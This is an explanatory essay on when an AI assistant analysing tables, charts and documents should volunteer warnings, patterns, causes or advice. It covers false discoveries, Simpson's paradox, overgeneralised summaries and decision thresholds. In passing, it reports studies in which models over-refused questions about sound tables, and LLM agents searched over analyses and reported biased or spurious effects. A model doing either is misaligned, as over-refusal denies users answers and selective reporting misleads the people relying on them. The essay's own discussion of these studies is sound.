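# How much unrequested interpretation an assistant should add when analyzing data

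## What counts as unrequested interpretation

Unrequested interpretation is anything an AI assistant says about a chart, table or document that goes beyond the question it was asked. It includes warning about a fault in the data, pointing out a trend, suggesting a cause for the trend, and advising on what to do. Such additions can help the reader avoid a mistake, but they can also lead to one.

Take a clinic manager who uploads a table of missed appointments and asks which month had the most. Going by the table, it was March, with 214. An assistant could add any of the following:

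- A data warning: one week in March appears in the table twice. Without the second copy March has 171 missed appointments, and January leads with 190.
- A pattern: patients missed 18% of appointments in January to March, and 14% from April.
- An explanation: the rate fell because the clinic began sending text reminders in April.
- A recommendation: the clinic should send more reminders.

A volunteered remark is anything the assistant says about the data that the manager did not ask for, and nearly all such remarks are of these four kinds. Researchers who build tests for data-analysis agents sort findings in much the same way. *InsightBench* (2024), a benchmark of business tables, has four types: descriptive (what happened), diagnostic (why), predictive (what comes next) and prescriptive (what to do). *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) added two more: exploratory findings, which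 are patterns or anomalies that nobody went looking for, and evaluative findings, which concern the quality of the data and the analysis. The clinic's data warning is evaluative, so the original list had no place for it, which is odd given how much can depend on such a remark. The clinic list has no heading for forecasts, but a claim that the rate will stay near 14% next winter is a pattern extended into the future, with some added risk.

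### Where the requested answer ends

The answer "March, with 214" matches the table but is wrong, because the manager asked about appointments, not rows in a file. The correct answer is "January, with 190." In this case the data warning is part of the requested answer, which includes whatever the assistant must say for that answer to be true. The pattern, the explanation and the recommendation are extras, because the answer would still be correct without them.

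Computer scientists made this distinction long before language models existed. One of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative speakers was not to say what they believe to be false. In the mid-1980s, Joshi, Webber and Weischedel argued in *Preventing False Inferences* that this was too weak for a question-answering system. If a true answer would lead the questioner to infer something that the system's own information contradicts, they argued, the system must add enough to block the inference. For example, someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. Most associate professors have tenure and Sam does not, so a good reply is "yes, but without tenure". Their follow-up, *Living Up to Expectations*, separates what a system must say to address the question truthfully, what it may have to add to avoid misleading, and what it can add merely to be helpful.

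Their account also explains why leaving something out can mislead. If the questioner expects an expert to mention any problem, the expert's silence implies that there is none. A manager who receives only "March, with 214" will reasonably assume that the table was reliable enough to count from.

People can infer almost anything, so an obligation to block every false inference would be endless. Joshi and colleagues therefore limited it to the knowledge the system had to consult to answer. This limit works well for the clinic. To count March's missed appointments, the assistant has to read the March rows, which include the repeated week. It does not need the number of appointments booked, which the missed rate depends on, or the date the reminders began.

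A more recent definition gives a test that a program can apply. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, call a cell of a table critical when it meets two conditions at once:

$$C = E \cap D(Q)$$

$E$ is the set of cells that contain an error a person can verify, and $D(Q)$ is the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to the question $Q$. If $Q$ is "Which month had the most missed appointments?", a misspelled doctor's name is in $E$ but not in $D(Q)$. January's correct count is in $D(Q)$ but not in $E$, and the second copy of the March week is in both.

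Read literally, the definition is a little too broad to separate requested from unrequested interpretation. Suppose the repeated week were in August instead, and August was nowhere near the top with or without it. The August cells would still be critical because their count enters the comparison, but correcting them would not change the answer. A stricter test is to correct the fault and answer the question again. If the answer changes, the warning about the fault is part of the requested answer. Otherwise the warning is unrequested, though probably welcome, because a file that repeats one week may well repeat others.

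Flagging the fault is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues gave three language models 154 faulty tables in three versions: unchanged, with every critical cell marked as an error, and with the errors repaired. Marking the errors made little difference to the models' accuracy. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. A busy manager who reads "note that one week appears twice" likewise knows where the error is but not what to do about it. The requested answer is "January, with 190, once the repeated week is taken out". If the assistant cannot tell whether the second copy is a mistake (two weeks could in principle have identical counts), the honest answer is March if both weeks are real and January if they are not.

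Whether a remark counts as unrequested interpretation depends on the question. If the manager had asked how to reduce missed appointments, a recommendation would have been the requested answer. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a questioner's stated goal from the intended goal behind it. In their running example, a student wants to drop a course, probably to avoid failing it. If the deadline for dropping has passed, "you can't" is true but suggests that nothing can be done, so an adviser who knows another way to avoid failing has to mention it. The manager's intended goal is harder to guess. The manager could be planning next year's staffing, filling in a form for head office, or settling an argument with a colleague, and the April fall would be worth mentioning only in the first case.

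People often make this kind of guess, and a remark can be welcome even if nobody asked for it. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) had participants answer yes-or-no questions in short scenes, such as a customer asking for iced tea in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. Participants mostly went beyond "no" and chose what to add based on what the customer was likely to want, so they offered the iced coffee and left out the wine. In a second experiment, only 3% of participants' replies listed everything available, compared with 42% of GPT-3's replies when it had no example to follow. That model is long out of date, but the contrast still illustrates the difference between a remark that serves the asker's purpose and one included just because the information was available.

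### Four levels of content

A second way to sort remarks is by how far they go beyond the chart. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, collected 2,147 sentences that people wrote about 50 charts and derived four levels of content from them. They wanted better descriptions for blind readers, but the levels apply to any sentence about a chart. The examples below suppose that someone has charted the clinic's corrected data.

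| Level | What the sentence conveys | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construction | Chart type, title, axes, labels, colours | "This bar chart plots the number of missed appointments for each month." |
| 2. Statistics | Averages, highest and lowest values, outliers, correlations, comparisons between points | "January had the most missed appointments, with 190." |
| 3. Visible trends | Overall shapes, complex patterns and exceptions, usually in everyday words | "The missed rate drops in spring and stays down." |
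| 4. Outside context | Explanations, current events, social and political background, knowledge of the field | "The rate dropped because the clinic began texting reminders in April." |

Lundgard and Satyanarayan call sentences at the first two levels perceiver-independent. A program can produce them from the data and the chart's specification without looking at the picture, and any two correct programs will agree. Levels 3 and 4 are perceiver-dependent, because a person or system has to look at the whole chart and judge that a change counts as a "drop" and not a wobble. Level 4 depends even more on the perceiver, because it draws on knowledge outside the data. In 2021 the two researchers thought that only people could write Level 4 sentences, apart from a few narrow systems. Assistants now write them fluently and without being asked, so the limit on these sentences is now whether there are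 grounds for them.

The clinic's pattern is part calculation and part interpretation. "18% in January to March, 14% from April" is Level 2 because it consists of two averages, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But splitting the year at the start of April was a judgment. Someone had looked at the months or knew about the reminders, and chose that split over others, so even a sentence made entirely of computed numbers can involve a judgment about which numbers to compute.

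The four kinds of volunteered remark do not match the four levels one to one. An explanation is Level 4 by definition. A recommendation is closest to Level 4, but it proposes an action, and the scale was built from descriptions. A data warning can fall at almost any level. A warning about a cut-off axis concerns the chart's construction, and one about a repeated week needs only a simple check of the rows. Outside context is needed to warn that the table shows patients missing appointments in a week when the clinic was closed.

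The scale sorts sentences by kind, not by whether they are true. "March had the most missed appointments, with 214" is a Level 2 sentence even though it is wrong. A Level 4 sentence can be well supported, as when the clinic's own records show that it shut for two weeks. In *VisText*, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) applied the scale to 12,441 charts with captions. They left out Level 4, trained models to write captions at the other three levels, and still found six broad categories of error in the models' captions. A higher level also does not mean a more useful sentence, since blind and sighted readers disagreed sharply about the value of Level 4.

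### Withholding and planting

An assistant can add too little interpretation or too much. If it reports March without mentioning the repeated week, it withholds something the manager needs, and the manager prepares for the wrong month. It adds too much when it credits the text reminders with a fall that merely began in the same month. The data do not support that unrequested explanation, which is in fact wrong, and the clinic may pay for more reminders because of it.

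When an assistant doesn't mention a problem in the data, it has often failed to notice it. *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark of tables with deliberately introduced faults, uses the term data awareness for the ability to detect such faults, work out what they imply and correct them. In the tests of *TabularMath* (2025), most models gave misleading answers from tables with missing or contradictory entries and did not alert the user. Some smaller models looked more careful, but mainly because they refused most questions, including those about sound tables. Models seem to be especially poor at flagging repeated entries. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) found that they acknowledged missing values in roughly half of their answers, and duplicates less often.

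Those models are old by now, but Zhang and colleagues still found large gaps in their October 2026 study, even though they had told the models to look for faults. When reading the table directly, the three models found every row that mattered in 44% to 61% of cases when those rows were near the top, and in 59% to 73% when they were near the bottom. None of the three (Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini) is among the strongest now available, and stronger models may well do better. But nobody tells the clinic's assistant to look for faults, and the March rows are near the top of a table that starts in January.

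Planting usually happens when an assistant slides from one type of question to another. The statisticians Leek and Peng (2015) divide data analysis into six types: descriptive, exploratory, inferential, predictive, causal and mechanistic. In their experience, the most common failure is to mistake one type for another. A descriptive analysis summarises the data at hand without further interpretation. An exploratory analysis searches for trends and relationships, and it can suggest an idea but rarely confirm it. An inferential analysis tests whether a pattern would hold beyond the data, and a causal analysis estimates what happens to one quantity, on average, when another is changed. The manager's question is descriptive. An assistant that answers it, mentions the April fall and then credits the reminders has gone from descriptive to exploratory to causal in three sentences, probably without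 any change of tone. Leek and Peng recommend labelling each step by its original intent. In the clinic's case, the assistant would say that it came across the April fall and has not tested it.

A blanket instruction to add less interpretation would reduce planting but make withholding worse, and an instruction to add more would do the reverse. The assistant therefore has to decide remark by remark. It can stay silent, ask by offering to look into something ("Would you like me to check how the missed rate changed over the year?"), or tell by stating the remark outright.

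The three options come from *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), which calls the last one "assist". In its first study, a researcher posing as an AI watched people explore a public dashboard and sent them messages. When one participant read 70% off a chart that showed 35%, the researcher gave the right figure. When the same participant was reading scattered values aloud and trying to make sense of them, the researcher only asked whether help would be useful. The first message corrected a misreading, while the second offered help with interpretation. The clinic's data warning differs from its other three remarks in much the same way.

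Khan and colleagues also treat silence as a decision, but users can't easily recognize it as one. Several people who tried the working system they built afterwards at first took its silences for lag, or assumed it was waiting for a question. Similarly, the clinic manager can't tell from a reply of "January, with 190, once the repeated week is taken out" whether the assistant saw the April fall and held it back or never worked out the rate. If the assistant asks whether to look further, the manager learns that there is more to look at, but asking isn't neutral either, because an offer to find out why the missed rate fell in April tells the manager that it fell.

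## How unsupported conclusions arise from tables, charts and documents

Suppose the manager accepts the offer and the assistant searches the table for anything notable about missed appointments. Even with the repeated week removed and all the sums correct, the assistant can still draw conclusions that the table doesn't support. It may make any of three errors, each of which needs its own fix: reporting a pattern that arose by chance, giving the wrong cause for a real pattern, or making a claim broader than the one in its source.

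### Patterns that arise by chance

Say the clinic has eight doctors, each working five days a week. The assistant compares each doctor's missed rate on each weekday with the clinic's overall rate, which makes 40 comparisons, and mentions any difference that is significant at the 5% level. A difference passes at that level if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. Now suppose that neither the doctor nor the weekday has any real effect. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes anyway is

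$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

So the assistant will probably find a pattern like "patients miss far more of Dr Okafor's Tuesday appointments", and on average it will find two such patterns. Each is a false discovery, a chance pattern reported as real.

Most tables contain some real effects too. If 4 of the 40 comparisons involve real effects and the assistant detects each one 80% of the time, it finds 3.2 of them on average. The other 36 comparisons produce an average of 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false findings. So 36% of the 5 findings are false, although people often take passing the test to mean a 5% risk of being wrong. This share depends on how many effects are real. It would be 6% with 20 real effects and 71% with only one.

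Keeping only the most striking differences helps less than one might expect, because rates vary more by chance in small groups. If the true rate of missed appointments is 15%, the rate for a doctor's Tuesdays will typically differ from that by about 8 percentage points by chance with 20 appointments, and by about 2.5 points with 200. A list sorted by size of difference therefore tends to have the smallest groups at the top.

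In *Towards Sustainable Insights or why polygamy is bad for you* (2017), Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues report that people in their online survey who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in "The Simpsons". They argue that tools which automatically suggest charts and correlations make such discoveries much more likely. An assistant that volunteers patterns is a tool of this kind, and it can also write a plausible explanation for the correlation.

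### Corrections, and why they need the whole search

A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 40 needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery at or below 5%, but the assistant also misses more real effects. Under the usual assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect falls to about a third.

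The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported findings, and tolerates a few of them as long as there are plenty of true ones. The steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.
2. Give the p-value at rank $k$ the limit $0.05 \times k / 40$.
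3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that finding and everything ranked above it.

Suppose the six smallest p-values in the clinic's search are these, and the other 34 are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
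| 4 | 0.0047 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0190 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | 0.0380 | 0.00125 | 0.00750 |

With no correction for multiple comparisons, the assistant reports all six results. The Bonferroni correction leaves one. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves four, because the fourth-smallest p-value is within its limit and the procedure also keeps every result with a smaller p-value, including the third, which just misses its own limit.

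Both corrections depend on the number of tests run, 40, which the manager usually doesn't have. If the assistant reports the first four findings without mentioning the other tests, a careful manager who applies Bonferroni to those four will divide 0.05 by 4 and get a limit of 0.0125, which all four pass. If the assistant reports only the fifth finding, it looks like a single test with a p-value of 0.019 and seems to need no correction.

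Often nobody can say how many comparisons were made before a conclusion was reached. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes an imaginary researcher, Eve, who looks through charts of census data and runs one formal test at the end. Every earlier chart in which she looked for a difference was also an implicit test and should be counted. If an assistant writes code to search a table, someone could count the comparisons in the code, but if it reads the table directly and remarks on whatever stands out, there is no record of what it compared.

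A further problem arises when each comparison depends on the last. For example, the assistant might notice Dr Okafor's Tuesdays, split them into mornings and afternoons, then split the mornings by patient age. *VizRec* (2018), a proposal for safer chart recommendations, explains that the standard corrections don't cover a search like this because they assume the set of tests was fixed independently of the data. Its simplest remedy is to test each finding on data not used in the search. The assistant could look for patterns in the clinic's first six months and check them on the next six, but that would leave only half the data to search.

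### How often searches go wrong

The best-known measurement of unsupported conclusions comes from a study of human analysts, *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). It used synthetic datasets, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. According to Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, 28 moderately experienced analysts explored the data with a charting tool and reported any observations they thought were reliable. Over 60% of the reported insights were false. The researchers also used questions and eye tracking to count the comparisons each analyst made, including those that led to nothing. Correcting for all these comparisons worked about as well as checking each insight against fresh data.

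That 60% probably overstates how careless analysts are. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that the charts gave participants no indication of uncertainty and that participants lost nothing by being wrong, so they may have reported as many insights as they could. An earlier study by Battle and Heer, which asked more focused questions, found error rates of at most 25%. In their experiment, Sarma and colleagues showed people 12, 16 or 20 graphs of regional sales at once and paid them according to how well they picked out the profitable regions. People who saw only the raw data points did worse than a rule that makes no correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than that rule, but not better than the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

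An assistant that points out patterns unasked is more like the participants in the 60% study than like people answering focused questions, because nobody has told it which question matters and it usually faces no penalty for a false remark.

Language models also produce extra false findings when they search. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, built randomized experiments from real databases in which the treatment had no effect. Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments, with ten rounds for each one. After each round, the model saw the estimated effect and could change which background variables it adjusted for. It then chose which analysis to report. The models reported an effect in 11.1% of the experiments, when 5% would be expected. Their first analyses, chosen before seeing any results, showed a false effect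 in 7.5% of experiments, so the search accounts for only part of the excess. The models could vary only the adjustments, for one treatment and one outcome, and scanning a whole table gives a model many more chances to find a false effect.

He and colleagues reduced the rate to 6.8% by restricting when the agent can change its analysis. The data arrive in batches, and the agent must decide how to analyze each batch before seeing the outcomes. It can use what it learns only to change the analysis of later batches. The clinic could do something similar by writing down in June how it will judge July's results.

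In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) studied a larger search, in which each agent's instructions included a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The instructions also told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset, in ten rounds of ten, and then chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew over the following rounds, and grew again when each agent chose its final model. A smaller gap remained even when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare.

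An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 finished reports, and at least two of three human experts approved 31 of the 40 they checked. Each analysis had taken about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues suggest publishing each result with an m-value, which is the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. Agents estimate it by running many such analyses and logging them all. When Miao and colleagues applied this method to a study in which 42 human research teams had analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results.

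No one gives the clinic's assistant a political belief, but a question like "did the reminders work?" suggests the hoped-for answer. That may not matter much, since Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which framing a question in one direction shifted AI analysts' results only modestly.

Researchers usually guard against this kind of selection by preregistering, which means committing to a hypothesis and an analysis plan before they collect the data. The manager's table already exists, so it is too late to preregister. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that the safeguard fails for research that relies on language models, because anyone can immediately run, inspect and revise such an analysis as often as they like. As its title suggests, it proposes committing to an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. Even a single, planned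 test can go wrong. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents make subtle errors of inference on well-defined hypothesis tests.

### A real pattern with the wrong cause

The assistant's explanation for the fall in the clinic's missed rate is wrong, even though the fall was not due to chance. If the table covers a full year with about 1,000 bookings a month, chance would produce a gap as large as 18% against 14% in fewer than one in a million such tables. The gap would remain statistically significant after any of the corrections above.

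The clinic has two sites. Both before and after April, patients miss 20% of their appointments at site A and 10% at site B. The numbers below are for an average month.

| | Bookings, January to March | Missed | Bookings, from April | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 800 | 160 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Site B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

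Neither site changed. The total fell because bookings moved from the site where patients miss more appointments to the site where they miss fewer. The total rate is an average of the two site rates, weighted by each site's share of bookings:

$$0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 18\%$$

$$0.4 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 14\%$$

Every 10 percentage points of bookings that move from A to B lower the total by 1 point. Here 40 points moved, which accounts for the whole fall, so none of it needs to be attributed to the text reminders. An assistant can check this by applying the new site rates to the old split of bookings. If the result is still 18%, the sites themselves haven't improved.

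The overall rate of missed appointments can fall even while both sites get worse. If the rate had risen to 21% at site A and 11% at site B, the clinic would have had 84 + 66 = 150 missed appointments in 1,000 bookings, and the assistant could have praised the manager for reducing the rate from 18% to 15%.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups. Edward Simpson described it in 1951, though according to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects about half a century earlier. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell used it in 1975 to examine apparent sex bias in graduate admissions. Román's *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) describes a medical case in which open surgery seemed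 slightly less successful than a less invasive procedure, but surgeons had used it more often on large kidney stones, which are harder to treat. Julious and Mullee, who pointed out the paradox in this case in 1994, concluded that only randomized trials could show whether a treatment had any effect.

An assistant could easily miss the problem at the clinic. The manager's original question needs only a monthly count of missed appointments, so it gives the assistant no reason to check the site column, if the table has one. If it doesn't, no further analysis of the table would reveal the shift, and the assistant can only say that missed appointments began to fall when the reminders started and that other things may have changed too.

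Splitting by site isn't always right, either. Suppose bookings moved because the text messages included a link for moving an appointment to site B. The table would look the same, but the reminders would have caused the shift, and the fall in the total would be a fair measure of their effect, as long as patients who move to site B really do then miss fewer appointments. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) describes the more familiar situation, in which a third variable influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing why the bookings moved, which the table doesn't show.

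This leaves an analyst with choices, which brings back the problem of searching. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* studies how a conclusion can reverse each time the analysis accounts for another variable, so an assistant that keeps splitting the data may find a split that supports almost any conclusion. In the immigration experiment, two agents got essentially the same negative estimate from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration instructions took it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent with pro-immigration instructions suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate, and adjusted for them. That suspicion was reasonable, but only the agent whose instructions made the result unwelcome raised it.

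A table can also suggest a false cause because of how its rows were selected. Suppose the clinic uploads a list of patients staff have flagged because they are seriously ill or keep missing appointments. Anyone on the list who isn't seriously ill must be there for missing appointments. Serious illness will therefore appear to make patients more reliable, even if it has no such effect among all the clinic's patients. This is Berkson's paradox, another of the traps in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. For Simpson's paradox, the benchmark gives a model no credit if it relies on the overall association without mentioning subgroups or confounding.

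The clinic can test the reminders by texting them to a random half of its patients at each site and comparing the two halves. An assistant could offer to plan that trial, which would help the manager more than a guess about the cause of April's numbers.

### Going beyond the document

When the upload is a document, the usual error is overgeneralization, which means drawing a conclusion broader or stronger than the source supports. Suppose the manager uploads a study which found that, among patients at three city clinics, those who received text reminders missed fewer appointments over six months. If the assistant summarizes this as "Text reminders reduce missed appointments," it omits the three clinics and the six months, and presents a past result about certain patients as a general rule.

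Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three kinds of change:

- A claim about specific or counted people becomes a claim about a whole category, as when "some patients in the trial" becomes "patients".
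- The past tense becomes the present, so that what happened in one sample seems to hold everywhere now.
- A description becomes advice.

In one of their examples, a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb was described in the abstract as one that "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek summarized this as a safe and effective treatment option with significant benefits.

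The number of generalized conclusions added varied widely between models, and so did the effect of the prompt. Each model below summarised 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives the number of additional generalized conclusions in the summaries.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
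| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models tested that way, and made such conclusions more likely in every one except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may produce them, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction doesn't mention scope. "Text reminders reduce missed appointments" may well be true, so checking a summary for false statements would give no reason to change it. One more specific remedy Peters and Chin-Yee propose is for developers to make models summarize results in the past tense.

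They also compared some of the models with human experts. Expert summaries of medical articles in NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors, contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles themselves did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries of the same articles as in the expert summaries.

These figures count departures from the source, which are not always errors. Other research may justify a broader claim, and some of the changes are slight. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts the same as dropping a restriction to one group of patients. The summaries rarely turned findings into advice. With a plain request, each of the four older models did so in 3 to 6 of 200 summaries. All ten models are now out of date. The newer ones did worse than the older ones in most cases, but the difference between Claude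 and LLaMA was larger than any trend, so the results are weak evidence about any particular assistant today.

A summary can also add something the source never stated. Ramprasad and colleagues call this circumstantial inference in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024). GPT-4 summarised a conversation that began "Hi, honey" and wrote that the speakers were discussing "their son". The conversation made that plausible, but nobody in it had said so. The clinic's explanation is similar, because the reminders and the fall are both on record but the assistant supplies the link between them. Such additions are hard to catch because they fit the rest of the summary, and a reader who has read only the summary has no reason to doubt them.

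### Misread charts and invented faults

Charts add a source of error because an assistant has to read the picture before it can interpret the data. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang et al., 2023) examines factual errors in AI-written chart captions. Most earlier work on captioning models had prioritized relevance and fluency over factual accuracy.

A chart can make a change look larger than it is. Suppose a colleague of the manager plots the fall in the missed-appointment rate from 18% to 14% as two bars on an axis that starts at 12%. The first bar is three times as tall as the second, so an assistant that compares their heights may report that the rate fell by two thirds, when it fell by less than a quarter.

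*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on charts like this. The models answered 26.4% of questions about misleading charts correctly, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. People also do badly on such charts, though not as badly as the models. The models scored 25.1% on charts whose axes didn't start at zero and 10.5% on cherry-picked charts, which show only a convenient part of the data.

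The researchers then tried six fixes on three of the weaker models, and two worked. The better one was to have the model extract the chart's numbers into a table and answer from the table alone. That raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15 to 20 percentage points, but errors in copying the numbers lowered two of the models' accuracy on honest charts by up to 8.5 points. Redrawing the chart with standard settings gave smaller gains but did not reduce accuracy on honest charts. Warning the model about the chart's fault in the prompt did not work, just as marking the errors in faulty tables did little for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Neither extracting the numbers nor redrawing the chart can do much about cherry-picking, because data left out of the original chart will still be missing.

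Newer models read charts much better. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a 53-question test based on one designed for people. The models scored 80%, 91% and 94%, and beat the general public on most questions. Claude's score is probably too low, because it tended to explain its answers at length, which led the grading script to mark some correct ones as wrong.

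Judging whether a chart is misleading was a separate skill from reading one. Seto and colleagues showed the same models 2,855 charts with a known fault and 285 with the fault removed. The prompt listed the possible faults with definitions, and the models had to name all that applied, or none. Claude, which had scored lowest on reading charts, did best on this task. No combination of chart type and fault was easy for all three models, and they also named many faults other than the known one. Dividing the totals by the number of charts gives the following averages.

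| Model | False warnings per misleading chart | False warnings per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The models gave about as many false warnings about a corrected chart as about a misleading one. The figures are probably somewhat high. A prompt that lists possible faults makes a model more likely to report some, and the most common false warning was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. Some of the corrected charts may also have had minor faults that the researchers didn't count. All three models have since been replaced, and their successors may do better.

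Still, these were data warnings, the kind of unrequested remark that looked safest in the clinic example. The manager there can check the repeated week in March by looking at the rows. A false warning about a chart can be harder to dismiss. Claude warned most often of cherry-picking, on corrected charts as well as misleading ones, and a manager who reads that warning about a colleague's chart may conclude that the colleague left out data on purpose.

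## Deciding whether to stay silent, ask or tell

An assistant can rarely be certain that a remark is right, and it would hold back useful warnings if it waited until it was. But if it mentioned everything plausible, the manager would have to sort the true remarks from the false ones. How sure the assistant should be before speaking depends on how much a correct remark would help the manager and how much harm a wrong one would do.

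### A threshold for speaking

The usual rule, set out in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), is that a program should act when the expected utility of acting is higher than that of doing nothing. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and decided whether to open the calendar. There are four possible outcomes, because the program either opens the calendar or doesn't, and the user either wants it or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of each choice is the average utility of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

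The same reasoning works for a volunteered remark. Let $p$ be the probability that the remark is right, $B$ the benefit to the manager if it is, and $H$ the harm if it is wrong, and count silence as zero. The expected utility of telling is

$$pB - (1-p)H$$

This is above zero when

$$p > p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

In the case of the repeated week in March, the second set of rows is probably a copy, but the assistant can't be sure. If the warning is a false alarm, the manager wastes a minute looking at the rows, which we can count as a loss of 1. If it is true, the manager avoids preparing for the wrong month, which might count as a gain of 20. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 0.05, so the assistant should mention the week even if it thinks a copy is unlikely.

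The assistant could also say that text reminders caused the April fall. If that is wrong, the clinic may pay for more reminders that don't help, a loss of 10. If it is right, the manager learns that the reminders are worth keeping, a gain of 5. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 5), or about 0.67, so an assistant that gives both remarks a probability of 0.5 should mention the week but not the reminders.

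These utilities are only illustrative, and the decision about the reminders is more sensitive to them than the decision about the warning. If the true warning were worth 5 instead of 20, its threshold would still be only 0.17. For the reminders, halving the harm lowers the threshold to 0.5 and doubling it raises the threshold to 0.8, so a reasonable disagreement about the harm could change the decision.

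Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), so if a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. The researchers surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, about imaginary patients. As the formula predicts, fewer chose to treat when the ratio of benefit to harm was lower. However, a model that also included regret and intuition matched their choices better, even though the researchers had told them the calculated threshold.

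### Offering to check

Horvitz also considered a third option, having LookOut ask whether the user wanted help. The clinic's assistant could likewise offer to check what lies behind the April fall. Suppose the manager loses 1 in time and attention from the offer, whatever the check finds, and that the manager accepts and the check settles the question. The options then compare as follows.

| Option | Reminders are the cause | Reminders are not the cause | Expected utility |
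|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 | 5p − 1 |
| Tell | 5 | −10 | 15p − 10 |

Silence is best when $p$ is below 0.2, asking between 0.2 and 0.9, and telling above 0.9. Without the option to ask, the assistant would start telling at 0.67, where telling is worth zero on average and asking is worth about 2.3.

For the repeated week, asking is worth 20p − 1 and telling is worth 21p − 1, so asking is never better, because the offer would take as much of the manager's time as a false alarm. In general, asking can be the best option only if the loss from asking is less than $HB/(H+B)$, which is 3.3 for the reminders and 0.95 for the week.

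Doctors face the same three-way choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that a doctor can do nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, order a test if its probability is in a middle range, and treat without testing if it is likely enough.

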